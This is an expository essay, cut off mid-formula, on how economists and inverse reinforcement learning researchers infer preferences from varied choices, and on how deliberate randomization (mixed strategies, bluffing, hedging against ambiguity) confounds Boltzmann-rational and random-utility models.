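# Inferring preferences from people who randomize on purpose

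## How preferences are inferred from choices, and where randomness comes in

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often work out what people want by watching what they do. Suppose a tennis player badly wants to win the point, so she sends half her serves to the returner's left and half to the right, in no detectable order, to keep the returner from guessing where the ball is going. A club player would recognize this strategy, but an observer who knows little about tennis might conclude that she has no preference between the two sides, or that she has one yet serves too carelessly to act on it.

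Other people vary their choices on purpose too. A poker player bluffs with some weak hands and folds others, and an investor torn between two funds may put some money in each. Even so, the standard methods for inferring preferences tend to lead to one of the observer's two conclusions. The way these methods work helps explain why.

### From choices to preferences

Economists use the method of revealed preference to infer what someone prefers from what they choose. A shopper who takes apples when pears cost the same prefers apples, at least that day. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point to the theorems that support this method, the most famous by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences obey certain consistency axioms, a single numerical scale (a utility function) represents them, and the person chooses as if to maximize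 its expected value.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is computer science's version of inferring preferences from choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical description of how much an agent values each outcome or action, and searches for behavior that earns a high total reward. IRL infers the reward function from the behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the agent already acts in the way that earns the most reward.

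Researchers in the two traditions infer preferences for different reasons. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of each. Economists estimated what Danish car buyers value under the country's very high tax on new cars, then used the estimates to predict what would happen under tax rates Denmark had hardly tried. Researchers working with Google Maps fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes that were 16 to 24 percent better by their measure.

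Neither group can observe preferences directly in the data. Both need a model of how preferences produce behavior, which they invert to infer preferences from choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes IRL this way. The simplest model assumes that people always take the best available option. As Rawat and Rust explain, a single decision maker facing a known environment nearly always has one best action in each situation, so this model predicts the same choice every time. Real people make different choices in what looks like the same situation, and a model that gives zero probability to some of those choices can't be fitted to the data. Strict maximization can explain the tennis player's choices only if left and right are worth exactly the same to her.

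### The Boltzmann model

So the observer needs some account of why choices vary. Most reward-learning research uses the Boltzmann-rational model, also known as softmax or logit choice, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b)),

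where v(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all the options b on offer, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks better options.

If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β is 1, then exp(1) is 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, so the person picks the better option with probability 2.718/3.718, or 0.731, and the worse one with probability 0.269. At β = 0, the person picks each option with probability 0.5, whatever the values are. At β = 5, the probability of picking the better option is 0.993, and it approaches 1 as β grows. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two values, so adding ten to both does not change them.

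Running the model in reverse is easy with two options. The logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β · (v(A) − v(B)).

If someone chooses A 73.1 percent of the time, the product of β and the gap is 1. That could mean a β of 1 and a gap of 1, or a β of 2 and a gap of one half, and more data will not distinguish the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers who estimate β from people's comparisons cannot determine it without a known reward to calibrate against.

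The tennis player's odds are even, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the product of β and the gap is 0. Under this equation, the observer must conclude either that the gap is zero and she has no preference, or that β is zero and she serves at random regardless of what she prefers.

The observer usually fixes β beforehand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to specify it. The value chosen strongly affects how much each observation counts. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to treat many kinds of behavior as choices from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, and switching a robot off is a choice against letting it carry on. In each case the robot multiplies its prior belief in a reward function by the Boltzmann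 probability of the choice it saw.

Suppose the observer sees ten serves, five to each side, and compares the hypothesis that the two sides are worth the same to the player with the hypothesis that left is worth 1 more. The serves favor equal worth by about 3.3 to 1 if β is set at 1, and by about 75 million to 1 if β is set at 5. So the more competent the observer assumes the player is, the more confident he becomes that she doesn't care where the ball goes.

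### Why beta counts as a measure of error

The name "rationality parameter" reflects how researchers understand β. Jeon and colleagues write that it "models how rational the human is", and they support this with a derivation. It assumes only that a person settles for choices that fall short of the best possible reward by some amount on average. The least committal distribution over those choices is the one with maximum entropy, a standard measure of spread. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and the larger the shortfall, the lower β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise describes β as capturing how good an optimizer the human is.

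In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model on their verdicts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically treat β as a fixed constant representing the annotators' reliability, and proposes letting it vary. A second language model estimates the probability that a verdict reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first thing one reads. The higher that probability, the closer β moves to zero and the less the verdict counts. This seems sensible for such biases, but the method doesn't account for an annotator who splits her verdicts on purpose. It would attribute her variation to unreliability, or to a small difference in quality between the answers.

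The Boltzmann model already has many critics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that evenly spread noise describes human behavior badly because people depart from the optimum in systematic ways. For example, people fear losses more than they value gains, and they respond to how a question is framed. This objection still treats the departures as errors. The tennis player is a harder case for the model because she may not be making an error at all.

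### Three explanations of variable choice

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) sort the many theories of variable choice into three classes and give a representative model for each.

One explanation for random choice is that people have stable preferences but sometimes fail to act on them by mistake. In the drift diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva use as their example, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options over time. Each piece of evidence moves a running total up or down, on average toward the better option, and the person chooses an option when the total crosses that option's threshold. If the options are close in value, the average movement is small, so noise can carry the total over the wrong threshold, and the decision takes longer.

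Another source of randomness is changing tastes. The person always chooses the option they value most, but how much they value each one changes between occasions with mood, information, company or the wording of the question. Economists call this random utility. They usually model each option as having a fixed value plus a random shock that the chooser sees and the analyst doesn't.

The two explanations can share a model. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) use the same random utility model but call the shock an error term. A person picks the worse option when the shock outweighs the difference in value, which happens more often when the difference is small. How consistently someone chooses an option therefore indicates their strength of preference, meaning the size of the value difference between the two options. Someone who picks tea over coffee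 95 times in 100 presumably likes tea much more than coffee, while someone who picks it 55 times presumably likes it only slightly more. Much applied work depends on this inference, which goes wrong if people vary their choices for some other reason.

Deliberate randomization is such a reason. People vary their choices because they prefer the mixture to any single option. In Agranov and Ortoleva's example, the chooser is unsure which of several utility functions to use and rates each option by the one that makes it look worst. If two gambles each do badly under a different function, a mixture of them may be tolerable under both. *Deliberately Stochastic*, which develops a formal theory of such choosers, distinguishes them from people whose choices vary involuntarily because of mistakes or changing tastes.

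Choices that fit the Boltzmann formula may not show which explanation is right, since all three can lead to it. Jeon and colleagues get the formula from a person who falls short of the optimum. Rawat and Rust show that random utility also gives it when the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell-like curve, with β as the inverse of their spread. A person who maximizes average value plus a bonus for variety produces it too, if the bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the choice probabilities. For example, with options worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, always taking the better option scores 1. Taking it with probability 0.731 and the other with probability 0.269 scores 0.731 in average value and 0.582 in entropy, for a total of 1.313, which is the highest score possible.

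Rawat and Rust doubt that people have a taste for entropy, writing that it isn't clear from an economic standpoint why people should care about the entropy of their own behavior. Pitis defends the entropy bonus as a principle for designing artificial agents, interpreting it as the value of being able to choose rather than having the outcome imposed. Neither position explains why a given person varied a given choice. Agranov and Ortoleva think deliberate randomization drives most of the variation in their experiment, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think noise explains inconsistency well enough.

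### When somebody is trying to predict the choice

Unlike the person choosing between gambles, the tennis player has an opponent. Game theory describes her behavior as a mixed strategy, a plan that picks among actions with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Suppose the server wins 70 percent of points when the returner guesses the wrong side and 50 percent when he guesses right. If both choose left and right equally often, she wins 60 percent of points whichever way she serves, and he does equally well whichever way he guesses. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The observer who said "no preference" was right that the two sides are worth the same against this returner, but he missed that this is true only while the returner can't predict her serve. If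 she always serves left and the returner catches on, she wins 50 percent.

Players in a Nash equilibrium make no mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced, lets them make some. Each player chooses better actions more often but not always, and each anticipates the others' randomness. In the usual logit form, player i chooses action a with probability

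pᵢ(a) = exp(λ · uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ · uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ)),

where uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) is the player's expected payoff from a when the others choose with probabilities p₋ᵢ. This is the Boltzmann formula with λ (lambda) in the place of β, except that the values now depend on how everyone else behaves, and everyone else is following the same formula. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that solves all the equations together.

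*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) works through a small case with a simpler response rule, in which players choose each option in proportion to its payoff. Two people choose between two locations. Because of crowding, location 1 pays V − p, where p is the probability that the other person also goes there. Location 2 always pays 0.5. In equilibrium, p must equal (V − p)/(V − p + 0.5). When V is 5/3, the solution is p = 2/3, whereas strict maximizers would both choose location 1 every time because it pays more even when crowded. When V is 1, the solution is p = 1/2, which is also the mixed Nash equilibrium, so an observer could not tell from choice frequencies alone whether the players were erring or mixing exactly.

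The tennis example has the same feature in a stronger form. With the invented winning rates, an even split solves the logit formula for every value of λ, from players who choose blindly to players who never err. McKelvey and Palfrey show that QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as λ grows, but in this example the two coincide at every λ. To tell a skilled mixer from a careless one, the observer needs a game with less symmetrical payoffs or other evidence, such as what the server does when the returner starts leaning left.

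Goeree and colleagues say the noise in QRE may come either from limited rationality or from influences on the players that the analyst can't see, and that economists more often assume the latter. They quote Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok's objection that QRE in its most general form can fit any behavior in any game of this type, and reply that it makes testable predictions once the shocks to different actions are independent and follow the same distribution.

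### When the error reading is wrong, and what it costs

Wrongly treating variation as error sometimes does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who follows the Boltzmann model, but with a different β from the one the learner assumes. The learner then recovers the expert's reward function multiplied by a constant. This leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, so the mistake doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know which option is best.

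That reassurance applies when the observer assumes the wrong amount of Boltzmann noise, but not when a person's choices vary for another reason. In that case, the damage depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. If he only wants to predict how often the tennis player will serve left next week against the same returner, "half the time" will probably do. If he wants to know how much she cares about winning, he can't learn that from her even split. If he is her coach and concludes that direction makes no difference, so she may as well practice one serve and use it every time, she will win up to ten fewer points in every hundred, based on the numbers above.

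## Theory: when choosing at random is the best choice

Without an opponent, the tennis player would have no reason to mix her serves. If her serve to the left is better, she should hit it every time. A standard theorem about sequential decisions generalizes this point and helps explain why so many methods treat variation as error.

The theorem concerns the Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent acting step by step. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action. It then collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent wants the highest expected total reward with later rewards discounted, then some deterministic policy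 does at least as well as every policy that randomizes.

For a single decision the proof takes one line. If one option is worth 10 and another 6, picking the first with probability p earns 10p + 6(1 − p), and an average of 10 and 6 can't exceed 10. For a sequence of decisions, let V(s) be the most the agent can expect to earn from state s onward, and let Q(s, a) be what it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterward:

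Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, γ (gamma) is the discount factor and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An agent that randomizes in state s earns at most an average of the Q values there, which can't exceed the largest of them. Always taking the action with the largest Q therefore costs nothing in that state. It does no harm in later states either, because what happens there depends on where the agent is and not on how it chose. Making the same replacement in every state gives a deterministic policy that no other policy beats.

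Under these assumptions, randomizing never helps, though it does no harm when two actions tie for best. An observer who accepts the assumptions can explain varied choices only by indifference or error, the two conclusions about the tennis player. But the assumptions are strong, and a person can gain by randomizing when one of them fails.

### Opponents who anticipate

When an opponent is trying to predict an agent's action, the consequences of that action depend on how likely the agent was to take it, which is not the case in a Markov decision process. The game below is a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

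| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. At Top and Left, Column would switch to Right. Row would then switch to Bottom, Column back to Left, and Row back to Top. An equilibrium must therefore involve mixing, and each player will mix only if both of their actions earn the same on average.

Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Top earns Row 320q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 280q. Bottom earns 40q + 80(1 − q), or 80 − 40q. The two are equal when 320q = 40, so Column plays Left one eighth of the time and Row expects 75 from either action. Now let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Left earns Column 80 − 40p and Right earns 40 + 40p, which are equal when p is one half. Column then expects 60.

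The calculation takes Row's probabilities from Column's payoffs and Column's from Row's. If the 320 were some other prize X (larger than 40), Column would play Left with probability 40/X and Row would still play Top half the time. Raising the prize from 80 to 320 cuts Column's use of Left from one half to one eighth and increases Row's expected payoff from 60 to 75, but Row's behavior stays the same. Exact equilibrium play therefore rules out an own-payoff effect, which is a change in a player's mixing when only that player's payoffs change. Experiments can test whether real players behave this way.

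If Column weren't reacting to Row, the theorem would apply again. Suppose Column plays Left 20 percent of the time, whatever Row does. Row then averages 96 from Top and 72 from Bottom, so Row should play Top every time. Row gains from randomizing only because Column responds to Row's probabilities. Suppose Column learns those probabilities before choosing, but not Row's actual move. If Row always plays Top, Column plays Right and Row gets 40. If Row always plays Bottom, Column plays Left and Row again gets 40. If Row plays Top 49 percent of the time, Left is slightly better for Column (60.4 against 59.6), so Column plays Left and Row averages 177.2.

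A very cautious Row would play Top one eighth of the time, which yields 75 on average whatever Column does. The equilibrium mix, which plays Top half the time, averages only 60 if Column always plays Right. So two Rows with the same payoffs would play Top at different rates if one played the equilibrium (50 percent) and the other maximized its worst-case average (12.5 percent). In the tennis example, an even split is both the equilibrium mix and the cautious one, because every point the server wins is a point the returner loses.

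### Bluffing

Bluffing in poker, or betting with a weak hand, can be a sound play even though the bluffer loses the bet if the opponent calls, as a small game shows. The pot holds 1 unit. The bettor has a strong hand or a weak hand with equal probability, and only the bettor knows which. The opponent's hand beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. The bettor can bet 1 unit or decline to bet. If there is no bet, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent can call by matching it or fold and concede the pot.

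In equilibrium the bettor bets every strong hand and half the weak ones, and the opponent calls half the time. A bettor who gives up with a weak hand earns 0, because the opponent's hand wins the pot. A bluff earns 1 when the opponent folds and loses 1 when the opponent calls. Each happens half the time, so bluffing also earns 0 on average.

The opponent also does equally well with either choice. Two thirds of the bets come from strong hands and one third from weak ones. Calling loses 1 against a strong hand and wins 2 against a weak one (the pot plus the bluffer's bet), which averages 0, the same as folding. Only a player with a strong hand has a clearly better option. Betting earns 1 if the opponent folds and 2 if the opponent calls, or 1.5 on average, while checking earns just the pot of 1.

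Bluffing benefits the bettor by raising what strong hands earn. With the equilibrium strategy, the bettor earns 0.75 per hand on average. If the bettor never bluffed and the opponent noticed, the opponent would fold to every bet, and the average would fall to 0.5. If the bettor bluffed with every weak hand, the opponent would always call. Strong hands would earn 2, weak hands would lose 1, and the average would again be 0.5. An observer who judged each action by its own return would miss this benefit, because bluffing with a weak hand earns no more on average than giving up.

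The right frequency depends on the size of the bet. With a bet of b into a pot of 1, the bettor should bluff with a fraction b/(1 + b) of the weak hands, and the opponent should call with probability 1/(1 + b). If the bet doubles from 1 to 2, the bettor bluffs with two thirds of the weak hands instead of half, even though the cards and the bettor's liking for bluffing haven't changed. A larger bet gives the opponent worse odds on a call, so the bettor can bluff more often before calling becomes profitable.

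People can hide a preference much as a bettor hides a hand by bluffing. A collector who bids only on the pieces she wants shows rival bidders which prices to run up. She may do better by sometimes bidding on pieces she doesn't want.

### Private reasons that look like chance

This account of mixing doesn't explain why Row would choose the half-and-half mixture in particular. When Column plays Left one eighth of the time, Row earns 75 from Top, from Bottom and from any mixture of the two. The half-and-half mixture only keeps Column indifferent, which doesn't benefit Row.

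Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered an explanation that game theorists call purification. Real players have small private inclinations that the payoff table leaves out. A player may slightly prefer Top today, for example, without the opponent knowing. Each player then almost always has a strictly best action, but their opponent can only assign probabilities to what they will do.

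The matching-pennies game shows how this works. Suppose Row gets a private bonus for playing Top, equally likely to be any amount from −1 to 1 point, and Column gets a separate bonus of the same kind for playing Left. In the equilibrium of this altered game, each player's bonus determines their move, so neither tosses a coin. Row plays Top when the bonus exceeds about −0.02, which happens 50.9 percent of the time, and Column plays Left when the bonus exceeds about 0.75, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. As the bonuses shrink toward zero, these frequencies approach the one half and one eighth of the original game's mixed equilibrium.

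To an outsider, these players seem to be randomizing, but they are choosing exactly as random utility describes. So in games, choice frequencies alone may not distinguish deliberate randomization from changing tastes.

Private information can make a player's deterministic choices look random to an opponent, even if that information has nothing to do with payoffs. A tennis player might serve left whenever the second hand on her watch points to an even number. She is following a fixed rule, but the returner can't see the watch. In *Purification and Independence*, Greinecker and Podczeck (2013) use such hidden randomizing devices to turn mixed strategies into deterministic functions of what a player privately knows. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions on the players' information, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a suitable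 deterministic one and barely change anybody's expected payoff, whatever the other players do.

In games with several moves, such as poker, a player may see an opponent make a move that has zero probability in equilibrium, and must still draw some conclusion from it. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) extends Harsanyi's approach to these games by adding an independent private shock to each player's payoff at every possible ending, and uses the shocks to work out which conclusions are reasonable.

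Purification makes it harder to tell whether a given player is randomizing. The variation in choices still isn't error, because Harsanyi's players make no mistakes. Their choices need not reveal large preferences either. Row's choice of Top shows only that a bonus worth at most one point was above a threshold, in a game with 320 points at stake.

### Hedging without an opponent

People may also want to randomize when nobody is trying to outguess them. In this case a different assumption of the theorem fails, namely that a mixture is worth the average of its parts. The economist Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that a person with convex preferences over gambles may prefer a mixture of two equally good gambles to either one. It then makes sense for her to vary her choices.

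Howard Raiffa described a simple case in 1961, in reply to a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A bet on red pays 100 if the ball drawn is red and nothing otherwise. Suppose a chooser judges every option by its worst case, meaning its expected payoff under the least favorable proportion of balls. The urn might contain no red balls, so she values the bet at 0 and would always choose a sure 20 over it.

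Now add a bet that pays 100 on black. By itself it is also worth 0 to her, but she can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whatever color comes out of the urn, she has a one-half chance of having bet on it, so her expected payoff is 50. More generally, if she chooses the red bet with probability r, the black bet with probability b and the sure 20 with probability s, her worst-case expected payoff is

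20s + 100 · min(r, b).

This is largest when r and b are both one half and s is zero. Adding the black bet raises the probability that she bets on red from 0 to one half.

Cutting the prize on red to 50 makes her bet on red more often. Her worst case is then the smaller of 50r and 100b, and she does best by betting on red two thirds of the time and on black one third. That guarantees her an average of 33.3, still better than 20. Because the prize on red is half as large, it takes two bets on red to balance one on black. An observer using the Boltzmann formula would conclude from her two-to-one odds that she values the bet on red more.

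Her situation resembles a game against an opponent who fills the urn to make her lose, and this reveals a weakness in Raiffa's argument. The coin protects her if the opponent must fill the urn before learning how it landed, but not if the opponent can wait for the toss. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, makes the corresponding point about beliefs. A chooser can evaluate the coin separately for each color of ball, which gives her an even chance of winning whichever color is drawn. Or she can evaluate it separately for heads and for tails, which leaves her with a bet at unknown odds however the coin lands. Saito considers both views legitimate.

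Saito's model has a parameter δ (delta), between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the chooser believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. She values a randomization at δ times the worst-case value of the mixture, plus (1 − δ) times the average of the worst-case values of its parts. In the example with two 100-point bets, the coin toss is worth 50δ + 0(1 − δ), or 50δ, so she prefers it to the sure 20 only if δ is above 0.4. Below that level she takes the 20 from both menus, so the black bet has no effect on her choices.

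Raiffa also assumed that people will abide by the result of the coin toss. Suppose the coin lands tails, which assigns the chooser the bet on black, but she can still take the sure 20. If she reconsiders, she will take the 20 because the bet's worst case is 0. If she foresees this, she has no reason to toss the coin. Saito cites a proof by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey that a dynamically consistent agent, roughly one who would not change her plans in this way, has no preference for randomizing. Hedging with a coin toss therefore requires a way to commit to the result. An experimenter or a computer could provide this by drawing one answer for payment.

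Whether people can hedge also depends on the menu. In Ellsberg's original questions, people compared a bet on a given color in the unknown urn with the same bet in an urn known to be half red and half black. They couldn't hedge because they didn't get to pick the color. Saito shows that when people can pick it, they demand less compensation for facing the unknown urn. At δ = 1 they demand none, even though they dislike uncertainty as much as before, so an observer would be wrong to infer that they don't mind it.

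A person can have reason to hedge even when she knows the odds. An early draft of *Deliberately Stochastic* gives a numerical example of the kind of cautious chooser that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, in this case one who is unsure which of two utility functions to use. She values each gamble at the lower of the two sure amounts it is worth under those functions. One gamble pays 5 with probability four fifths and otherwise nothing, and it is worth 4 under the first function and 2 under the second. Another pays 2 with probability four fifths and 12 with probability one fifth, and it is worth 2.88 under the first function and 4 under the second. She therefore values the gambles at 2 and 2.88, and prefers a sure 3 to either one. But if she takes the first gamble with probability 14/39 (about 36 percent) and the second with probability 25/39, the mixture is worth about 3.28 under both functions,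 so she never chooses the sure 3 when all three options are available.

### Regularity and what it can test

Raiffa's example and the two-function example both violate Regularity, the property that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Every random-utility model, which explains random choice by changing tastes, satisfies Regularity. If a person in such a model picks red from a menu of red, black and 20, she values red above 20 on that occasion, so she would also have picked red from a menu of red and 20. She is therefore at least as likely to pick red from the smaller menu. The worst-case chooser never picks red from the smaller menu but picks it half the time from the larger one, so no random-utility model can reproduce her choices.

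The Boltzmann model fails for a related reason. It makes the odds of choosing red over the sure 20 depend only on the values of those two options, so adding black shouldn't change them. But for the worst-case chooser, the odds entirely favor the 20 without black and entirely favor red with it. No single pair of values can fit the choices from both menus, even approximately, whatever β is.

The published version of *Deliberately Stochastic*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger, Ortoleva and Riella, shows how general this is. In their model, a person with stable preferences considers every distribution of prizes she could produce by mixing the options on a menu, and picks the mixing probabilities that produce the one she likes best. She cares about the final distribution and doesn't enjoy the randomizing itself. Observed choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy a consistency condition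 called Rational Mixing. In its simplest form, the condition applies when the distribution a person ended up with from one menu was also available from a second menu. The first menu must then not have contained anything plainly better than what she ended up with from the second. One distribution is plainly better than another if it makes high prizes more likely, whichever threshold one uses for "high".

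The main theorem concerns people who randomize for a reason other than indifference. The test is whether a person who mixes two options keeps mixing them when either one is made slightly worse. Someone who was hedging will, but someone who was breaking a tie will always take the other option. If a person's preferences are continuous and she ever passes this test, she must violate Regularity in some menu. Conversely, if she never passes it, her ties can be broken in a way that satisfies Regularity in every menu.

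The proof follows the pattern of Raiffa's coin. It starts with two options that a person likes to mix and adds a third that is a slightly worse version of her ideal mixture. When all three are available, she ignores the third and mixes the first two. If the second is removed, she can no longer make that mixture, so she chooses the third nearly always and the first less often than before. The first two options are complements, like a left and a right shoe, whereas random utility models treat all options as substitutes.

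Hedging also undermines the use of choice frequencies to measure strength of preference. Under the Boltzmann model, if someone picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she picks A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices, because the gap in value between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. *Deliberately Stochastic* proves that anyone who hedges in the sense of its model breaks this rule for some set of options. Her choice frequencies depend on how well two options complement each other, so they don't come from differences on a single scale of value.

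Violations of Regularity have other causes too, so they aren't proof of hedging. In many experiments, people become more likely to choose an option when the experimenter adds a decoy that is clearly worse than that option. The hedging model can't explain this, since an inferior option never belongs in the best mixture. The model can accommodate some related effects, such as the popularity of a compromise between two extremes.

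Some deliberate randomizers, moreover, satisfy Regularity. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki study people who maximize expected utility minus a cost that depends on the choice probabilities,

Σ [u(z) · p(z) − c(p(z))],

where p(z) is the probability of choosing option z and c is a convex function. Convexity means the cost rises faster and faster as a probability grows, which can make it worthwhile to spread choices out. The entropy bonus that leads to the Boltzmann formula is a special case. These people randomize because spreading their choices is attractive in itself, and as *Deliberately Stochastic* notes, they never violate Regularity. A violation therefore rules out both random utility and this kind of taste for variety, while a person who passes may still be randomizing on purpose.

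### Memory, constraints and exploration

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. In a well-known puzzle in decision theory, a driver wants to leave the highway at the second of two identical-looking exits but can't remember whether one has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit expects 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. A driver who could remember would pass the first exit, leave at the second and get 4.

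Constraints can also make randomizing worthwhile. Suppose a factory earns 10 a day at full power and 6 at low power, but a permit allows full power on only a quarter of days on average. Choosing full power with probability one quarter each day earns 7 a day on average, compared with 6 from always running at low power. A fixed schedule of one day in four would do just as well if the factory can keep count. Some constraints, however, apply to the probabilities themselves. Saito mentions two people who toss a coin to decide who gets a good they can't divide. If fairness requires that each have an equal chance, no deterministic decision will satisfy it.

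Exploration makes a person's choices vary, but they needn't be random. The theorem applies to an agent who knows what each action leads to. Somebody new in town doesn't know which restaurants are good, so she may pass up her current favorite to try another. If she starts with definite beliefs about the restaurants and updates them after each meal, her beliefs become part of the state, and the theorem again guarantees an optimal plan without randomness. Designers of learning algorithms often add randomness anyway because the optimal plan is hard to compute.

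Exploration also makes sense only when there is something to learn. The restaurant-goer's choices should settle down as she gains experience, and she has no reason to explore if she never finds out how the meals taste. Yet *Deliberately Stochastic* cites many experiments in which people give different answers to the same question even though they get no feedback between answers.

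## Theory: what random choices can reveal about preferences

Suppose an observer watches many rounds of the matching-pennies game from the last section without seeing the payoff table. He learns that Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one eighth of the time, and he tries to work out what the two players want. His answer will depend on how he thinks those frequencies came about.

### What each player's frequencies reveal

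Suppose he assumes that both players are in exact Nash equilibrium. Row uses both actions, so Top and Bottom must earn Row the same on average. If R(Top, Left) is Row's payoff when Row plays Top and Column plays Left, and q is the probability that Column plays Left, then

q · R(Top, Left) + (1 − q) · R(Top, Right) = q · R(Bottom, Left) + (1 − q) · R(Bottom, Right).

Collecting the terms gives

[R(Top, Left) − R(Bottom, Left)] / [R(Bottom, Right) − R(Top, Right)] = (1 − q) / q.

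The numerator is what Row gains from playing Top instead of Bottom when Column plays Left. The denominator is what Row gains from playing Bottom instead of Top when Column plays Right. Since q is one eighth, the first gain must be seven times the second. In the actual table the gains are 280 and 40, so the observer's inference is correct.

The same steps give an equation for Column's payoffs C, where p is the probability that Row plays Top:

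[C(Top, Right) − C(Top, Left)] / [C(Bottom, Left) − C(Bottom, Right)] = (1 − p) / p.

With p at one half, Column's two gains must be equal, and in the table both are 40.

Row's probability of playing Top, p, doesn't appear in Row's indifference equation. The observer therefore learns about Column's payoffs from how often Row plays Top, and about Row's payoffs only from Column's frequencies and the fact that Row uses both actions. If Row never played Bottom, the equation would become an inequality, with Top earning Row at least as much as Bottom.

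Even perfect data leave much about Row's preferences undetermined. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by ten leaves the equation true, so the observer can't tell how much Row cares. Adding 500 to both of Row's payoffs under Left also leaves it true, so he can't tell whether Row hopes that Column will play Left. Reversing the sign of every payoff, so that Row loses 320 instead of winning it, still leaves Row indifferent when Column plays Left one eighth of the time, so the observer can't even be sure of the sign. The reversed game has two stable pairs of fixed choices, Top with Right and Bottom with Left. The observer may find it odd that the players never settled on one of them, but the mixture is still an equilibrium.

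In larger games, the equations constrain the payoffs even less. If each player has ten actions, Row has 100 payoffs and the observer has at most nine equations for them.

### Feasible payoff sets

One response is to keep every payoff table for which the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate this collection, called the feasible payoff set, in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. A table belongs to the set if, for each player, all the actions in use earn the same average payoff and no unused action earns more. The observer can narrow the set later using other knowledge about the game, for example that it is symmetric.

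An observer sees only a sample of rounds, so his estimated set of payoff tables will differ from the true set. Barbara and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between −1 and 1 and measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a table in either set to the nearest table in the other. They prove that no fixed number of rounds can guarantee a small error if the players are in exact equilibrium.

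The trouble comes from actions that players rarely use. If Column always plays Left and Row always plays Bottom, Top can be much worse than Bottom for Row. But if Row plays Top once in a thousand rounds on average, exact equilibrium requires Top and Bottom to be worth the same to Row. An observer who watches 100 rounds of the second case has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing Top. The data will then look the same as in the first case, although the feasible sets are far apart.

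Estimation becomes possible if every action in use has at least some minimum probability π_min. The number of rounds needed is then on the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of actions per player, ε is the error the observer will tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The first term is roughly how long it takes to see every action that the players use. It comes to about 300 rounds if π_min is 1 percent and δ is 5 percent. The second term is the time needed to measure the frequencies accurately, and it quadruples when ε halves. A simple procedure achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often each player takes each action, then keeps every table for which those observed frequencies would be an equilibrium.

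Real players are unlikely to be in exact equilibrium, so Barbara and colleagues also let each player fall short of the best available payoff by up to α. This removes the need for a minimum probability, but for small ε the number of rounds becomes

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε² · α),

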